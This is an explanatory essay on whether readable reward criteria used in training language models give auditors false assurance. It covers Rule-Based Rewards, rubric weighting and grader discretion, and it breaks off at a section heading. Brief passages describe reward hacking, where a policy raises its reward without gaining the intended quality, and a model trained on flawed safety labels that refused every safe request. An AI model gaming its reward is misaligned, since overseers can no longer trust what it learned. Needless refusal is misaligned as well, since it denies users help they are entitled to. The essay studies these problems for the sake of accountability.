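# Whether readable reward criteria give auditors false assurance

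## How written reward criteria work, and which parts an auditor can read

Written reward criteria are plain-language statements of what a language model's response should or should not do. A typical one is "The response contains a short apology." Developers use these criteria to compute a reward while training the model. A second language model, the grader, reads each response and decides whether each statement is true of it, and a formula converts those decisions into a number. Developers have adopted the method quickly since 2024, partly because outsiders can read the criteria. A regulator or journalist with no access to the model's code can read them and form a view of what the developer was trying to teach. But the criteria are only one part of the reward calculation, and outsiders usually cannot inspect most of the rest. How much they can safely conclude from the criteria alone is an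 open question.

### Rewards and learned reward models

A developer builds a chat model in stages. A neural network first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text, then trains on sample conversations that show the kind of answer the developer wants. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. In this stage the model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes responses to a stock of prompts. Some procedure attaches a number to each response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. That number is the training reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the goal of the stage as

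maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, r is the reward, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. The second term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference version of the model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The developer's preferences about a particular response can affect training only through r, which is a single number.

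For a sum or a piece of code, a program can supply r by checking the answer. Most requests have no answer key. The usual substitute has been a learned reward model: a second neural network that scores a response after training on records of which of two responses people preferred. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

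P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If response A scores two points more than response B, the formula predicts that a person would choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network's parameters until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The annotators in that procedure recorded which response they liked better but not why, and the network learned to reproduce the pattern of their choices. Even the size of a score means little on its own, because the formula uses only differences between scores (adding ten points to every score would change no prediction). So a person who learns that a response scored 2.2 cannot tell whether the score came from its accuracy, its length or its tone. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog,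 warn that these networks train on millions of human judgments and can pick up labeling artifacts and biases that their makers do not fully understand.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident at OpenAI in which a model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. It had been trained against a reward model that learned from human safety labels. The team traced the fault to the data. Only a third of the labeled examples for safe requests included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model scored needless refusals nearly as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training set. The team found the problem from the finished model's behavior, because the reward model contained no written criteria that anyone could have read and corrected beforehand.

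### Rule-Based Rewards, step by step

The same OpenAI paper proposed a remedy, Rule-Based Rewards, and most current practice goes back to it. Earlier methods also used written rules. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) trained a reward model to detect rule violations, using more than 14,000 conversations that people had annotated. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a language model compare responses against general principles and trained a reward model on the comparisons. Both methods used the rules to train a model that then produced the reward. In Rule-Based Rewards, Mu and colleagues instead put the grader's verdicts on the rules directly into the reward.

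Their procedure starts with two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories and defines which ones count as unsafe; the version in the experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behavior policy then assigns each category one of three response types. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement of inability to help. A user who writes about wanting to end their life should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their emotional state and declines to describe methods. A request to classify or translate a hateful text falls under "comply", because handling such material differs from producing it. The paper doesn't cover how a company should arrive at these policies; it assumes that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated.

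Next, the team broke the policies down into 21 yes/no statements about a response, called propositions, such as that it contains a short apology, criticizes the user's moral values, refers to itself in the third person, or includes disallowed content. The team made the propositions this narrow because it had observed that language models are more accurate at answering a specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than at rating a text against a long policy.

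For each response type, ranking rules use the propositions to place a response in one of five classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed". For a hard refusal, the rules require an apology and a statement of inability, make a response with judgmental language unacceptable, and put one with disallowed content in the lowest class. Encouragement to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesired in a hard one.

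For each proposition, the team wrote a classification prompt that described the policy, gave a few solved examples and told the grader to answer only yes or no. Instead of the answer itself, they used the probability the grader assigned to "yes" as against "no", a number between 0 and 1. They multiplied the relevant probabilities to get one for each of the five classes. These numbers are the features, written φ_i, and there are 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. To tune the prompts, the team labeled 518 responses by hand and revised the wording until the grader mostly agreed with them. Grader accuracy rises steeply with model size. The team used an internal model trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at recognizing disallowed content.

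The last step turns features into a reward:

R_tot = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

R_rm is the score from a learned reward model, trained here only on judgments of helpfulness. Each w_i is a weight that sets how much feature i adds to or subtracts from the total reward. The opaque network therefore stays in the calculation, and the rules correct its score. When a request deserves a refusal, the rules have to provide nearly all of the distinction between good and bad responses, because the helpfulness model alone failed to separate a perfect refusal from a rude one, or either from a harmful answer.

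Nobody at OpenAI chose the weights in the main experiments by hand. For each prompt the team generated four responses: an ideal one, two flawed ones, and one with the worst fault for that type of request. The ranking rules put them in order. A fitting program then looked for weights that reproduce the order in the *total* reward, by minimizing this quantity over all pairs in which the rules place response a above response b:

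max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a))

It reaches zero only when the better response scores at least one point higher than the other. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Human evaluators on the team then compared the resulting models on two measures, the share of responses free of disallowed content and the share of safe requests that the model did not refuse. The harmonic mean of the two was 97.1 for the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards, 91.7 for the one trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one with neither kind of safety training. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used Rule-Based Rewards in its safety systems since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to continue.

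### How a response that breaks a rule can win

An example with invented numbers shows a consequence of adding the two scores that is easy to miss in the formula. A user asks for malware. Response A apologizes briefly and declines. Response B also apologizes and declines, but calls the request shameful, which breaks one rule. The example assumes that only three features matter, the weights are the ones in the table, and the grader is certain of its answers.

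| | Learned reward model | Apology (+0.4) | States inability (+0.6) | Judgmental (−1.5) | Sum of rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | yes | yes | no | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| Response B | 2.2 | yes | yes | yes | −0.5 | 1.7 |

B wins because of the 2.2, and nobody can say what the 2.2 was for. Training will therefore make responses like B more likely relative to responses like A. Someone who had only the rules would have predicted the reverse, and would have found nothing wrong with the rules or with the grader, which caught the violation.

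The example is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because the fitting step is meant to make such cases rare. For this pair the quantity above is 1 + 1.7 − 1.5 = 1.2, so there is reason to change the weights. A weight of −2.7 on judgmental language would lower B's score to 0.5 and bring the quantity to zero. But the same weight applies to every request of its type, and some misrankings remain. With the largest grader, Mu and colleagues found that a flawed response outscored the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for compliance. These rates are small, but they describe responses that the team generated for the purpose. A policy in training may produce other kinds, including ones that gain reward without gaining the quality the reward was meant to track, which is called reward hacking.

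The rule is written as a yes/no statement, but the penalty also scales with the grader's confidence. If the grader had put only a 30% probability on B being judgmental, the penalty would have been 0.45 instead of 1.5, and B's total would have been 2.75.

### Rubric rewards since 2025

The methods that followed mostly dropped the learned reward model and wrote separate criteria for each prompt. A set of criteria for one prompt is a rubric, a term from school grading. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the reward the form that has since become common:

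r = (Σ w_j c_j) / (Σ w_j)

Each c_j is 1 if the grader finds criterion j met and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that the response meets, from 0 to 1. In the experiments, every criterion had a label, and the researchers set the weight for each label by hand at 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", which marks an error to avoid.

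In a rubric with one criterion under each of those labels, the weights sum to 2.9. A response that misses only the Essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. A response that meets the Essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two gets the same score. Someone reading the rubric would probably take "Essential" to mean that a response fails without it, but in the reward that criterion has the same weight as one Important and one Optional criterion together.

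Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the grader receives the whole rubric with its labels and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, with no separate verdicts for a formula to combine. This version gave the strongest results overall. The researchers noted that the explicit weighted sum was easier to interpret but could be brittle, and they left the choice to practitioners. For a developer who cares mainly about performance, their evidence favored the version that is harder for an outsider to follow.

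The number of criteria also limits what an auditor can read. OpenAI's 21 propositions fit on a page. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, working from reference answers. That makes roughly 140,000 to 400,000 criteria for the medical set alone, and although each is a readable sentence, no one will read them all.

Later work varies the method in ways that an auditor can't see from the criteria alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses negative weights for undesirable properties. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the grader judges the whole rubric in one pass, while other methods have it judge one criterion at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to check criteria with a definite target, such as a time or a list, and a language model to judge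 the "fuzzy" remainder. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to describe images faithfully, combines the rubric score with a separate check of the final answer, and a single confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. Its grader receives the response and the criterion but not the image.

Training models on written criteria has become ordinary practice. Shan and Shao tabulate 19 methods, 15 of them dated 2026. They also list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models whose training used rubric-like criteria, though this use is only partly documented. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics began as tools for evaluating models and became training signals. It classes OpenAI's propositions as the most fine-grained kind, in which every criterion is a minimal yes/no question. *From Relevance to Utility*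 (2026) describes how rubrics supervise the retrieval, ranking and selection of pages in Tencent's Yuanbao Search. Cost is not a major obstacle. The small training run in *Autorubric* (2026), with 402 prompts and about seven expert-checked criteria for each, cost around $12 in grader fees.

### What outsiders can read, and what they cannot

Six parts determine the reward in these systems. The table shows what each part controls and what two influential papers released. The last column is a rough judgment of common practice in research, which is more open than commercial training.

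| Part | What it settles | Mu and colleagues | Gunjal and colleagues | Usually published in research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the criteria | What the grader looks for | Yes, with a sample policy | Yes, as two datasets | Yes |
| Grader prompt | How the grader receives each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader's own weights | The verdict on each response | No, internal model | No, commercial model (gpt-4o-mini) | Sometimes |
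| Aggregation weights | How much each criterion counts | Fitting code | Yes; none exist in the single-rating version | Often |
| Added reward model | Whatever the criteria leave out | No, internal model | None | Seldom, if it is the developer's own |
| Choice of training prompts | Where the criteria ever apply | Counts by type | Yes | Often |

The "yes" for OpenAI's text needs a qualification because Mu and colleagues state that their content policy is only an example and "does not reflect any real content policies". Readers can learn from the paper how OpenAI turned rules into rewards, but not which rules shaped GPT-4o mini.

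Some graders are closed, while others can be downloaded. *Autorubric* used rewards from a Gemini model that outsiders can reach only through Google's service. *MatrixReward* (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose weights anyone can download, so an outsider can give the same response to the same grader and see its verdict. This is useful to an auditor, but only as a way to run the grader, since reading its billions of weights wouldn't explain a verdict.

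OpenAI has published the code that fits its aggregation weights, but nobody outside the company can recompute the weights used in training, because the code minimizes a quantity that depends on an internal reward model. That quantity contains R_tot, which in turn contains the reward model's term, R_rm. If OpenAI replaced the reward model, the same rules would need different weights to produce the same ranking.

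The choice of training prompts can matter as much as some of the rules. Mu and colleagues kept their propositions fixed and changed only the mixture of requests in training. When they raised the number of soft-refusal prompts from about a quarter of the number of compliance prompts to roughly the same number, the style of soft refusals improved. When they changed the ratio of hard-refusal to compliance prompts, the balance between safety and needless refusal shifted. Two developers could therefore publish identical criteria and train models that behave differently. The prompts can also come from public sources. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, trains on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and holds back another 500 for testing.

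Besides the six parts, training produces the policy's responses and the grader's yes/no verdict on each. The responses are plain text, so a record of them and their verdicts would be as readable as the criteria. Developers could keep this record, but they seldom publish it. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) comes with numerical tables and plotting code, but its reproducibility statement lists training code, model checkpoints and per-response judgments as not included.

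Publishing the reward criteria leaves two obstacles for auditors. First, developers withhold some parts that a person could read, such as the record of verdicts or the real content policy, though a contract or law could require their disclosure. Second, even full disclosure of the inside of a grader or learned reward model would not give auditors readable reasons for its outputs.

### Legibility, auditability and false assurance

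An auditor is anyone outside the training team who has to judge whether a model was trained as its developer says. Auditors include hired assessors, regulators, researchers and journalists, and their access differs. A hired assessor may be allowed to see logs, while a journalist normally has the published text and the finished model.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditability from legibility in a report on managing the risks of AI agents, a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. Both properties matter to an auditor. They call a system auditable if authorized parties can reconstruct and verify what it did, and legible if people can understand its decisions. These definitions concern agents acting in the world, but they also apply fairly well to rewards. A reward is legible to the extent that a person can understand what it favors, and auditable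 to the extent that the person can work out why a particular response earned the reward it did and check that explanation.

In the invented example above, the rules are perfectly legible, but an auditor would also need the weights, the grader's verdicts and an explanation of the 2.2 to work out why response B earned 1.7. That explanation does not exist even inside the company. A reward has partial legibility when an auditor can read some of its parts but not others. The grader's discretion is its freedom to settle cases that the written criteria leave open. Mu and colleagues also used the word "discretion" in criticizing earlier methods, whose broad instructions left the grader to decide what counts as harmful.

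Supporters of rubrics often claim that they are auditable as well as readable. Xie and colleagues describe explicit criteria as "interpretable, auditable", and Shan and Shao speak of auditable components. *Autorubric* more cautiously describes rewards from rubrics as interpretable but, unlike a programmatic check, impossible to verify deterministically. Xie and colleagues' own formula supports this caution, since it replaces the learned score with the decision of a language model given the rubric. The criteria are now in plain text, but a neural network still judges whether a response meets them.

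False assurance is confidence in a system that exceeds what the auditor's evidence supports. Publishing the reward criteria can increase both the evidence and the confidence, since an auditor who reads a rubric knows more than one who has only a bare reward model, and will also tend to feel surer. Readable criteria can therefore both help and mislead the same auditor. The disagreement is over whether evidence or confidence increases more, and whether auditors can obtain enough of the remaining parts of the system to close the gap.

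## The case that readable criteria mislead auditors

An auditor who reads a rule against lecturing users learns something about what the developer wanted. But the auditor may also conclude that the model doesn't lecture users, and may stop asking for the records that would show whether it does. An auditor examining a learned reward model has no rule to read, so they are less likely to make this mistake.

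Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Auditors can read the criteria, but they cannot predict from the text which verdicts the grader will give.
2. Training shapes the model's behavior according to the verdicts, and the text has an effect only through them.
3. Reading the text raises auditors' confidence about the model's behavior more than it raises their knowledge of it.
4. Therefore auditors who have read the text are more confident than their evidence supports.

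The claim that a model's behavior follows the grader's verdicts is close to true by construction, since the criteria enter the reward only through the grader. Training pushes the model toward what the reward favors, though how closely the finished model matches it is an empirical question.

Whether auditors can predict verdicts is an empirical question. Most people could guess nearly every verdict on "The response contains a short apology." They would do worse on whether a response is judgmental, and worse still on whether it respects legitimate viewpoints. So the premise holds more for some criteria than for others.

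The argument depends most on its claim about confidence, which is also empirical. Because this claim concerns the psychology of auditors, no fact about graders or training can establish it, but experiments on how far people trust readable rules bear on it directly. It also tacitly assumes that auditors had roughly the right degree of confidence before they read the criteria. An auditor who began far too suspicious could overreact to a well-written rubric and end up with about the right confidence.

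Someone could accept this argument and still want developers to publish their criteria, because an overconfident auditor may know more than an ignorant one. To show that publication leaves auditors worse off, a critic must also show that auditors rely on the readable text in place of checks they would otherwise have made. Scholars of government and organizations have written about this kind of substitution for decades, though their subjects were officials and companies.

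### The forest and the tables

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called a society "legible" when officials could survey and manage it from the center. Early modern rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity. Over several centuries, their officials introduced permanent last names, standard weights and measures, property maps and population registers. Each replaced varied local customs with a standard system that a central office could record.

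His main example is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The state wanted to know how much revenue its forests would yield, and the old method of dividing a forest into equal plots and cutting one a year gave poor forecasts. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried a more exact method on a sample plot. His assistants walked abreast through the trees with nails in five colors, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so the ones left over gave a count of trees by size. Mathematicians then worked out the volume of salable wood in a standard tree of each size. Foresters could use the resulting tables to estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest.

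The tables covered timber but not the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine, the birds, the insects or the undergrowth. Then the foresters changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. In the extreme case, Scott writes, nobody would have to look at the forest, because a forester could read it accurately from the tables and maps in his office.

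This worked very well for one generation of trees, which could mean eighty years. Growth fell in the second generation of conifers. One estimate that Scott quotes puts the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first planting seems to have lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and the new forest, without litter or much animal life, did not replenish that soil. The tables had been accurate about timber for decades, but they left out the soil, where the problem developed.

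This part of Scott's story bears most closely on auditors. A developer can faithfully apply an honest rubric even though the qualities that matter most to users depend on something no criterion covers. An auditor who reads 20 sensible criteria has to work out unaided what is missing.

Scott also explains why written rules never contain everything that makes them work. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow the rulebook to the letter and production nearly stops, because every workplace depends on informal practices and improvisations that nobody has written down. He uses the Greek word *mētis* for knowledge that comes only from practical experience. He criticizes grand planners for dismissing this knowledge while their plans depended on it.

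A rubric rule such as "The response contains judgmental language" is usable only by a reader who already knows what people find judgmental, and the grader gets that knowledge from its training. The written rule depends on this knowledge in the same way that rules depend on practical experience in Scott's sense, though it isn't practical experience itself. Auditors who have only the rule are missing the knowledge needed to apply it.

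Scott accepts that states need legibility. He calls their simplifications vital to "the maintenance of our welfare and freedom", and says that public-health measures and relief for the poor depended on them. His later Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own. These names work well for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher sending help to a car crash needs to know which road it is on, and the state's name, Route 77, identifies it.

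The disasters in Scott's book, such as forced collectivization and villagization, required legibility combined with an overconfident faith in scientific planning, a state willing to coerce, and a society too weak to resist. On his account, the harm comes when powerful people act on a simplified record and nobody outside can object. Publishing reward criteria gives outsiders something to object to, so on this point his theory supports publication.

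### Rules that stand apart from the work

Scott's foresters believed in their tables, but sociologists have studied organizations that keep a set of rules everyone can see and do their work some other way. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organization's formal structure, meaning its blueprint of offices, programs, goals and policies, from its daily activity. Field researchers had often found that staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and evaluation systems were too vague to coordinate much. These findings conflicted with the usual theory that organizations adopt formal structures because such structures coordinate work efficiently.

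Meyer and Rowan proposed that organizations adopt many structures because society regards them as proper. A personnel department or a research unit brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival whether or not it improves the work. Following such structures strictly can also interfere with the work. Organizations deal with this conflict by decoupling, which means letting what people do differ from the formal structure. Inspecting the work would expose the difference, so outsiders and managers rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

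If regulators, customers and researchers come to expect written criteria from a responsible developer, every developer has a reason to produce them, and a reader who finds them may feel that inspection is unnecessary. A developer might also publish criteria chiefly to look safer than it is, a practice called safety-washing, but Meyer and Rowan's mechanism doesn't require any intent to deceive.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in one respect. An employee handbook can go unread and affect nothing, but the text of a criterion does affect the grader, so changing it would usually change some verdicts. Decoupling therefore has to occur at particular points. The developer may publish one version and train on another, the formula may give a criterion too little weight to matter often, an added reward model may outweigh it, or the grader may interpret the words differently from the public.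 An auditor could investigate each of these separately, which is more than an outsider can usually do with a company's culture.

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power (1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. As those demands grew, organizations' internal control systems took on a public role, and auditors came to examine the systems more than the work. Power argues that public expectations of audits fit poorly with what audits can deliver, and he questions the way audits produce assurance.

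An auditor could confirm that an AI developer has written criteria, has a procedure for revising them, and tuned its grader prompts against a set of hand-labeled responses. The auditor might then conclude that the reward process is under control. Each finding could be correct even if the auditor never looked at any of the grader's verdicts from the training run.

Power also argues that audits impose their own values on the organizations they examine, often with harmful effects. For reward criteria, this suggests that developers who expect an audit will favor criteria that are easy to check. For example, it is easier to check whether a medical answer recommends seeing a doctor than whether that recommendation was wise. A rubric full of easily checked criteria would please an auditor who wanted clear answers, but it would leave more of what matters to patients out of the reward. Power wrote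 about human institutions, so applying his argument to AI developers is an extrapolation.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who apply rules in direct contact with the public. They have too many cases, too little time and conflicting goals, so they have to use discretion, and they develop routines and shortcuts to cope. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the policy the public experiences. An observer can learn part of how a city treats welfare applicants from the statute, but much of the rest only by watching caseworkers.

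Like Lipsky's caseworkers, a grader applies written rules to individual cases, and its accumulated verdicts amount to the policy the model learns. Its discretion comes from whatever the criteria leave open, not from the overload that makes caseworkers cut corners. A city's caseworkers also disagree with one another, so one person's odd reading of a rule affects only that person's clients, but a single grader usually decides every case in a training run. If it mistakes polite disagreement for judgmental language, it will tend to do so throughout the run, with no other grader's verdicts to offset the error.

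### How far the analogy holds

Training most resembles the administrative cases in that the measure changes what it measures. Foresters first described a forest, then planted one that fitted the description. Similarly, a rubric starts as a standard for judging responses the policy already writes, and training then makes the policy write responses that score well on it.

The comparison with the forest doesn't obviously help the case against readable criteria. The replanted forest matched the tables better than the old one had, and by the same reasoning a rubric should describe a model better after training than before. An auditor who reads "The response contains a short apology" and predicts that the finished model apologizes when it refuses will probably be right.

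But training fits the model to the verdicts, and a verdict is only a sign of the quality that the criterion names. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound describes how France taxed houses by the number of their windows and doors, which assessors could count from outside, on the reasonable assumption that bigger houses have more of them. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The assessors' counts remained correct but became a worse guide to the size of the house, and Scott writes that the damage to rural people's health lasted for more than a century. Reward hacking works the same way, with the policy adjusting whatever the grader responds to. The window tax can't show how often that happens with written criteria, which is a question for experiments.

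The analogy breaks down when an outsider wants to test a doubtful verdict. A researcher who suspects that a caseworker treats one group of applicants more harshly can't have the caseworker decide last year's cases again with only the applicants' names changed. The caseworker would remember the files, guess the purpose and behave accordingly, or might have retired. A grader retains nothing between runs unless someone feeds it back in, and it returns the same verdict for the same response and criterion, apart from some random variation. An auditor can change one word of the response to see whether the verdict changes, and can repeat the test thousands of times at little cost.

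The premise about predicting verdicts is still literally true, but it is much less damaging, because auditors with access to the grader can find out a verdict they may be unable to predict from the text. Administrative writers did not have to consider officials whose verdicts could be found out this way.

Auditors need access to the grader, however, and that often depends on the developer. When the grader is an internal model, outsiders can rerun it only if the developer lets them, and they have to trust that the model they receive is the one that trained the policy. In Cato Unbound, Scott also discusses the film *Witness*, in which a detective looks for a boy in an Amish community where nobody has a telephone and many families share a last name. The detective makes no progress without the help of the boy's mother. Scott's point is that outsiders who can't find their own way need a local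 guide, who can mislead them. An auditor who receives verdicts only through the developer depends on a guide in the same way, even if the criteria are easy to read.

### When the grader settles a contested word

The arguments so far concern how well an auditor can learn what the grader does. According to a newer argument, there would be a problem even if auditors knew every verdict in advance. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the processes by which people normally argue over and justify meanings.

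In one of their examples, an Iowa school district in 2023 had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. The Bible is a borderline case because it contains passages that allude to sex, but anyone who sees only a yes/no answer can't tell that. The criterion was public and only two words long, yet a parent who read it would not have known what would happen to the Bible.

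A criterion can be open to interpretation because its terms are ambiguous or because they are vague. A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is vague if its meaning is settled but its boundary is not, as with "tall". Developers can reduce ambiguity by defining their terms, but even a detailed definition of harmful content leaves borderline cases that the grader must decide. A longer, more careful rubric should therefore reduce the problem but not remove it. The reduction can be large, as with OpenAI's propositions for its Rule-Based Rewards, one of which is whether a response refers to itself in the third person. That leaves little room for interpretation.

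Broad criteria leave much more room for interpretation. OpenAI has also published a rubric that a grader uses to score ChatGPT's answers for political bias. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that its key terms include "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which mean different things in different political traditions. This rubric is for evaluation, not training, but the same problem would arise in training and have larger consequences, because the grader's understanding of "legitimate" would shape the behavior of a model that many people use.

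People and institutions also settle the meaning of contested words, but the paper gives three reasons why it is worse for a language model to do so. Language models are cheap and always available, so a single way of settling a term spreads across a vast number of cases. People tend to take a model's confident output as the answer, where they might argue with a colleague's opinion. And courts and agencies settle meanings through recognizable procedures, with identifiable authors whose decisions others can appeal, while a model's choice usually has none of these. The paper calls this a displacement of interpretive authority from publicly accountable people to the designers and deployers of models.

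They also object to what they call normative smuggling, in which the model makes a value judgment and presents the result as though it followed from the words. This objection supports the argument about auditors, because a published criterion makes the judgment look more neutral. An auditor who sees only a score of 0.3 is likely to ask who decided it, but if the score is attached to "fails to respect legitimate viewpoints", it looks like the application of a rule, and the auditor's attention goes to the rule.

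People who make this case cite a study by He and colleagues, who had a panel of separately trained judge models apply the principles of Anthropic's constitution to the same scenarios. The models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. That principle is one of the broadest anyone has tried to train on, so the result is weak evidence about narrow criteria. But someone reading the principle could not know what it required without knowing which model would apply it.

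He and colleagues regard the disagreement as a defect, and propose refining the rules or constraining how models interpret them until the verdicts agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity, so agreement among the models would only hide the choice. They would be more troubled if every judge model had reached the same verdict, since that would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. If they are right, an auditor who checks only for consistency could pass a grader that has settled a moral question for everyone.

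A developer can fairly answer that somebody has to settle borderline cases, because a training run needs a number for every response and a company that left those cases unsettled could not train on them. The paper partly agrees. It says that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and that the choice becomes a concern only when it causes one of the harms the paper lists. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often those harms occur, nor does it establish that a learned reward model would be any better. Such a model settles the same contested cases from its annotators' preferences, without a written term that anyone could challenge.

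Some proposed remedies would help auditors directly. One, from a talk on content moderation, has a model judge each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. Another would have models compare new cases with decided examples, somewhat as a common-law judge does with precedents. OpenAI's classification prompts already included a few solved examples for the grader. A developer that published several hundred would show readers far more about how its grader behaves than a better-worded rule could.

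### How much a published text should change an auditor's mind

The dispute is about the gap between how much a text should raise an auditor's confidence and how much it does. A developer *enforces* its criteria if the grader's verdicts mostly agree with what an ordinary reader would take the text to mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor initially thinks 60% of developers enforce their criteria. Of the developers who do, 95% publish a good text, meaning one that is clear, sensible and detailed, and so do 90% of those who don't.

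The 90% figure doesn't require many developers to be dishonest. A team can write excellent criteria in good faith and still fail to enforce them because its grader applies the words differently from how the public understands them. Polished criteria also take little effort to produce, since any developer can have a language model write them.

The developer under audit publishes a good text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it enforces its criteria is

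P(enforces | good text) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 0.61

Reading the text should have raised the auditor's estimate that the developer enforces its criteria by about one percentage point. A developer that enforces its criteria is only about 1.06 times as likely to publish them as one that doesn't (0.95 versus 0.90).

Now suppose the auditor is impressed by the text and treats it as four times as likely under enforcement as without it. A probability of 0.60 is odds of 1.5 to 1, and multiplying by four gives 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. The evidence supports 0.61, so the remaining 0.25 is false assurance. The gap widens if the developer publishes a second good text on another subject and the auditor makes the same mistake.

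| What the auditor has read | Probability the evidence supports | Probability the impressed auditor reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One good text | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Two good texts | 0.63 | 0.96 |

The row for two texts treats them as independent evidence, which is generous, since the same writers probably produced both.

By the same numbers, if the developer publishes no good text, the probability of enforcement falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.04), or 0.43, because only 5% of enforcing developers fail to publish one, compared with 10% of the others. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a missing or careless text than to a good one.

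An auditor who starts out too suspicious can overreact and still end up with about the right amount of trust. If the evidence supports 0.60 at the outset but the auditor begins at 0.30, the same fourfold overreaction brings them to 0.63, almost exactly where they should be. So an experiment showing that people trust a system more after reading its rules would not establish that they trust it too much unless the researchers also knew how much trust the system deserved.

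The example is obviously biased because it covers only enforcement. An auditor can learn other things from a text with near certainty, such as whether the developer wrote any criterion about medical advice, and may want to know them. The example's conclusion also depends on enforcing and non-enforcing developers publishing good texts at similar rates. If 95% of enforcing developers publish one, a fourfold judgment is correct only if no more than about 24% of the others do, which would require a text that is hard to produce without enforcing it.

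A test of the grader could come much closer to that. Suppose the auditor collects 200 responses, uses the published text to decide what each verdict should be, and compares these answers with the grader's. Suppose 90% of developers who enforce their criteria would pass, and 20% of the others. A pass would then multiply the odds that the developer enforces its criteria by 4.5, raising the auditor's probability from 0.61 to 0.88. This is slightly higher than the impressed auditor's figure, but now the evidence supports it. The test depends on the published criteria, because without them the auditor would have nothing to compare the verdicts with.

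## The case that partly readable criteria improve accountability

Defenders of partly readable rewards start from the point that auditors can't show a grader has departed from its criteria unless they have the criteria. They can grant that graders misjudge cases and that readers trust well-written rubrics too much, and still think that critics compare rubrics with the wrong alternative. No developer offers a reward that an outsider could read in full. A developer that gave up written criteria would most likely go back to a learned reward model, which would give outsiders even less to examine.

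In OpenAI's work on Rule-Based Rewards, Mu and colleagues had people rank responses to users who mentioned self-harm. Some annotators preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped anyone in another country. A reward model trained on those rankings would tend to favor the American number, and no document would record that preference. Had the developer written it as a criterion, such as "The response gives the number of a US suicide hotline", a reader in Kenya could have objected before training began. The reader wouldn't have needed to know anything about the grader, because the fault was in the preference itself.

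### Breaking an announced rule

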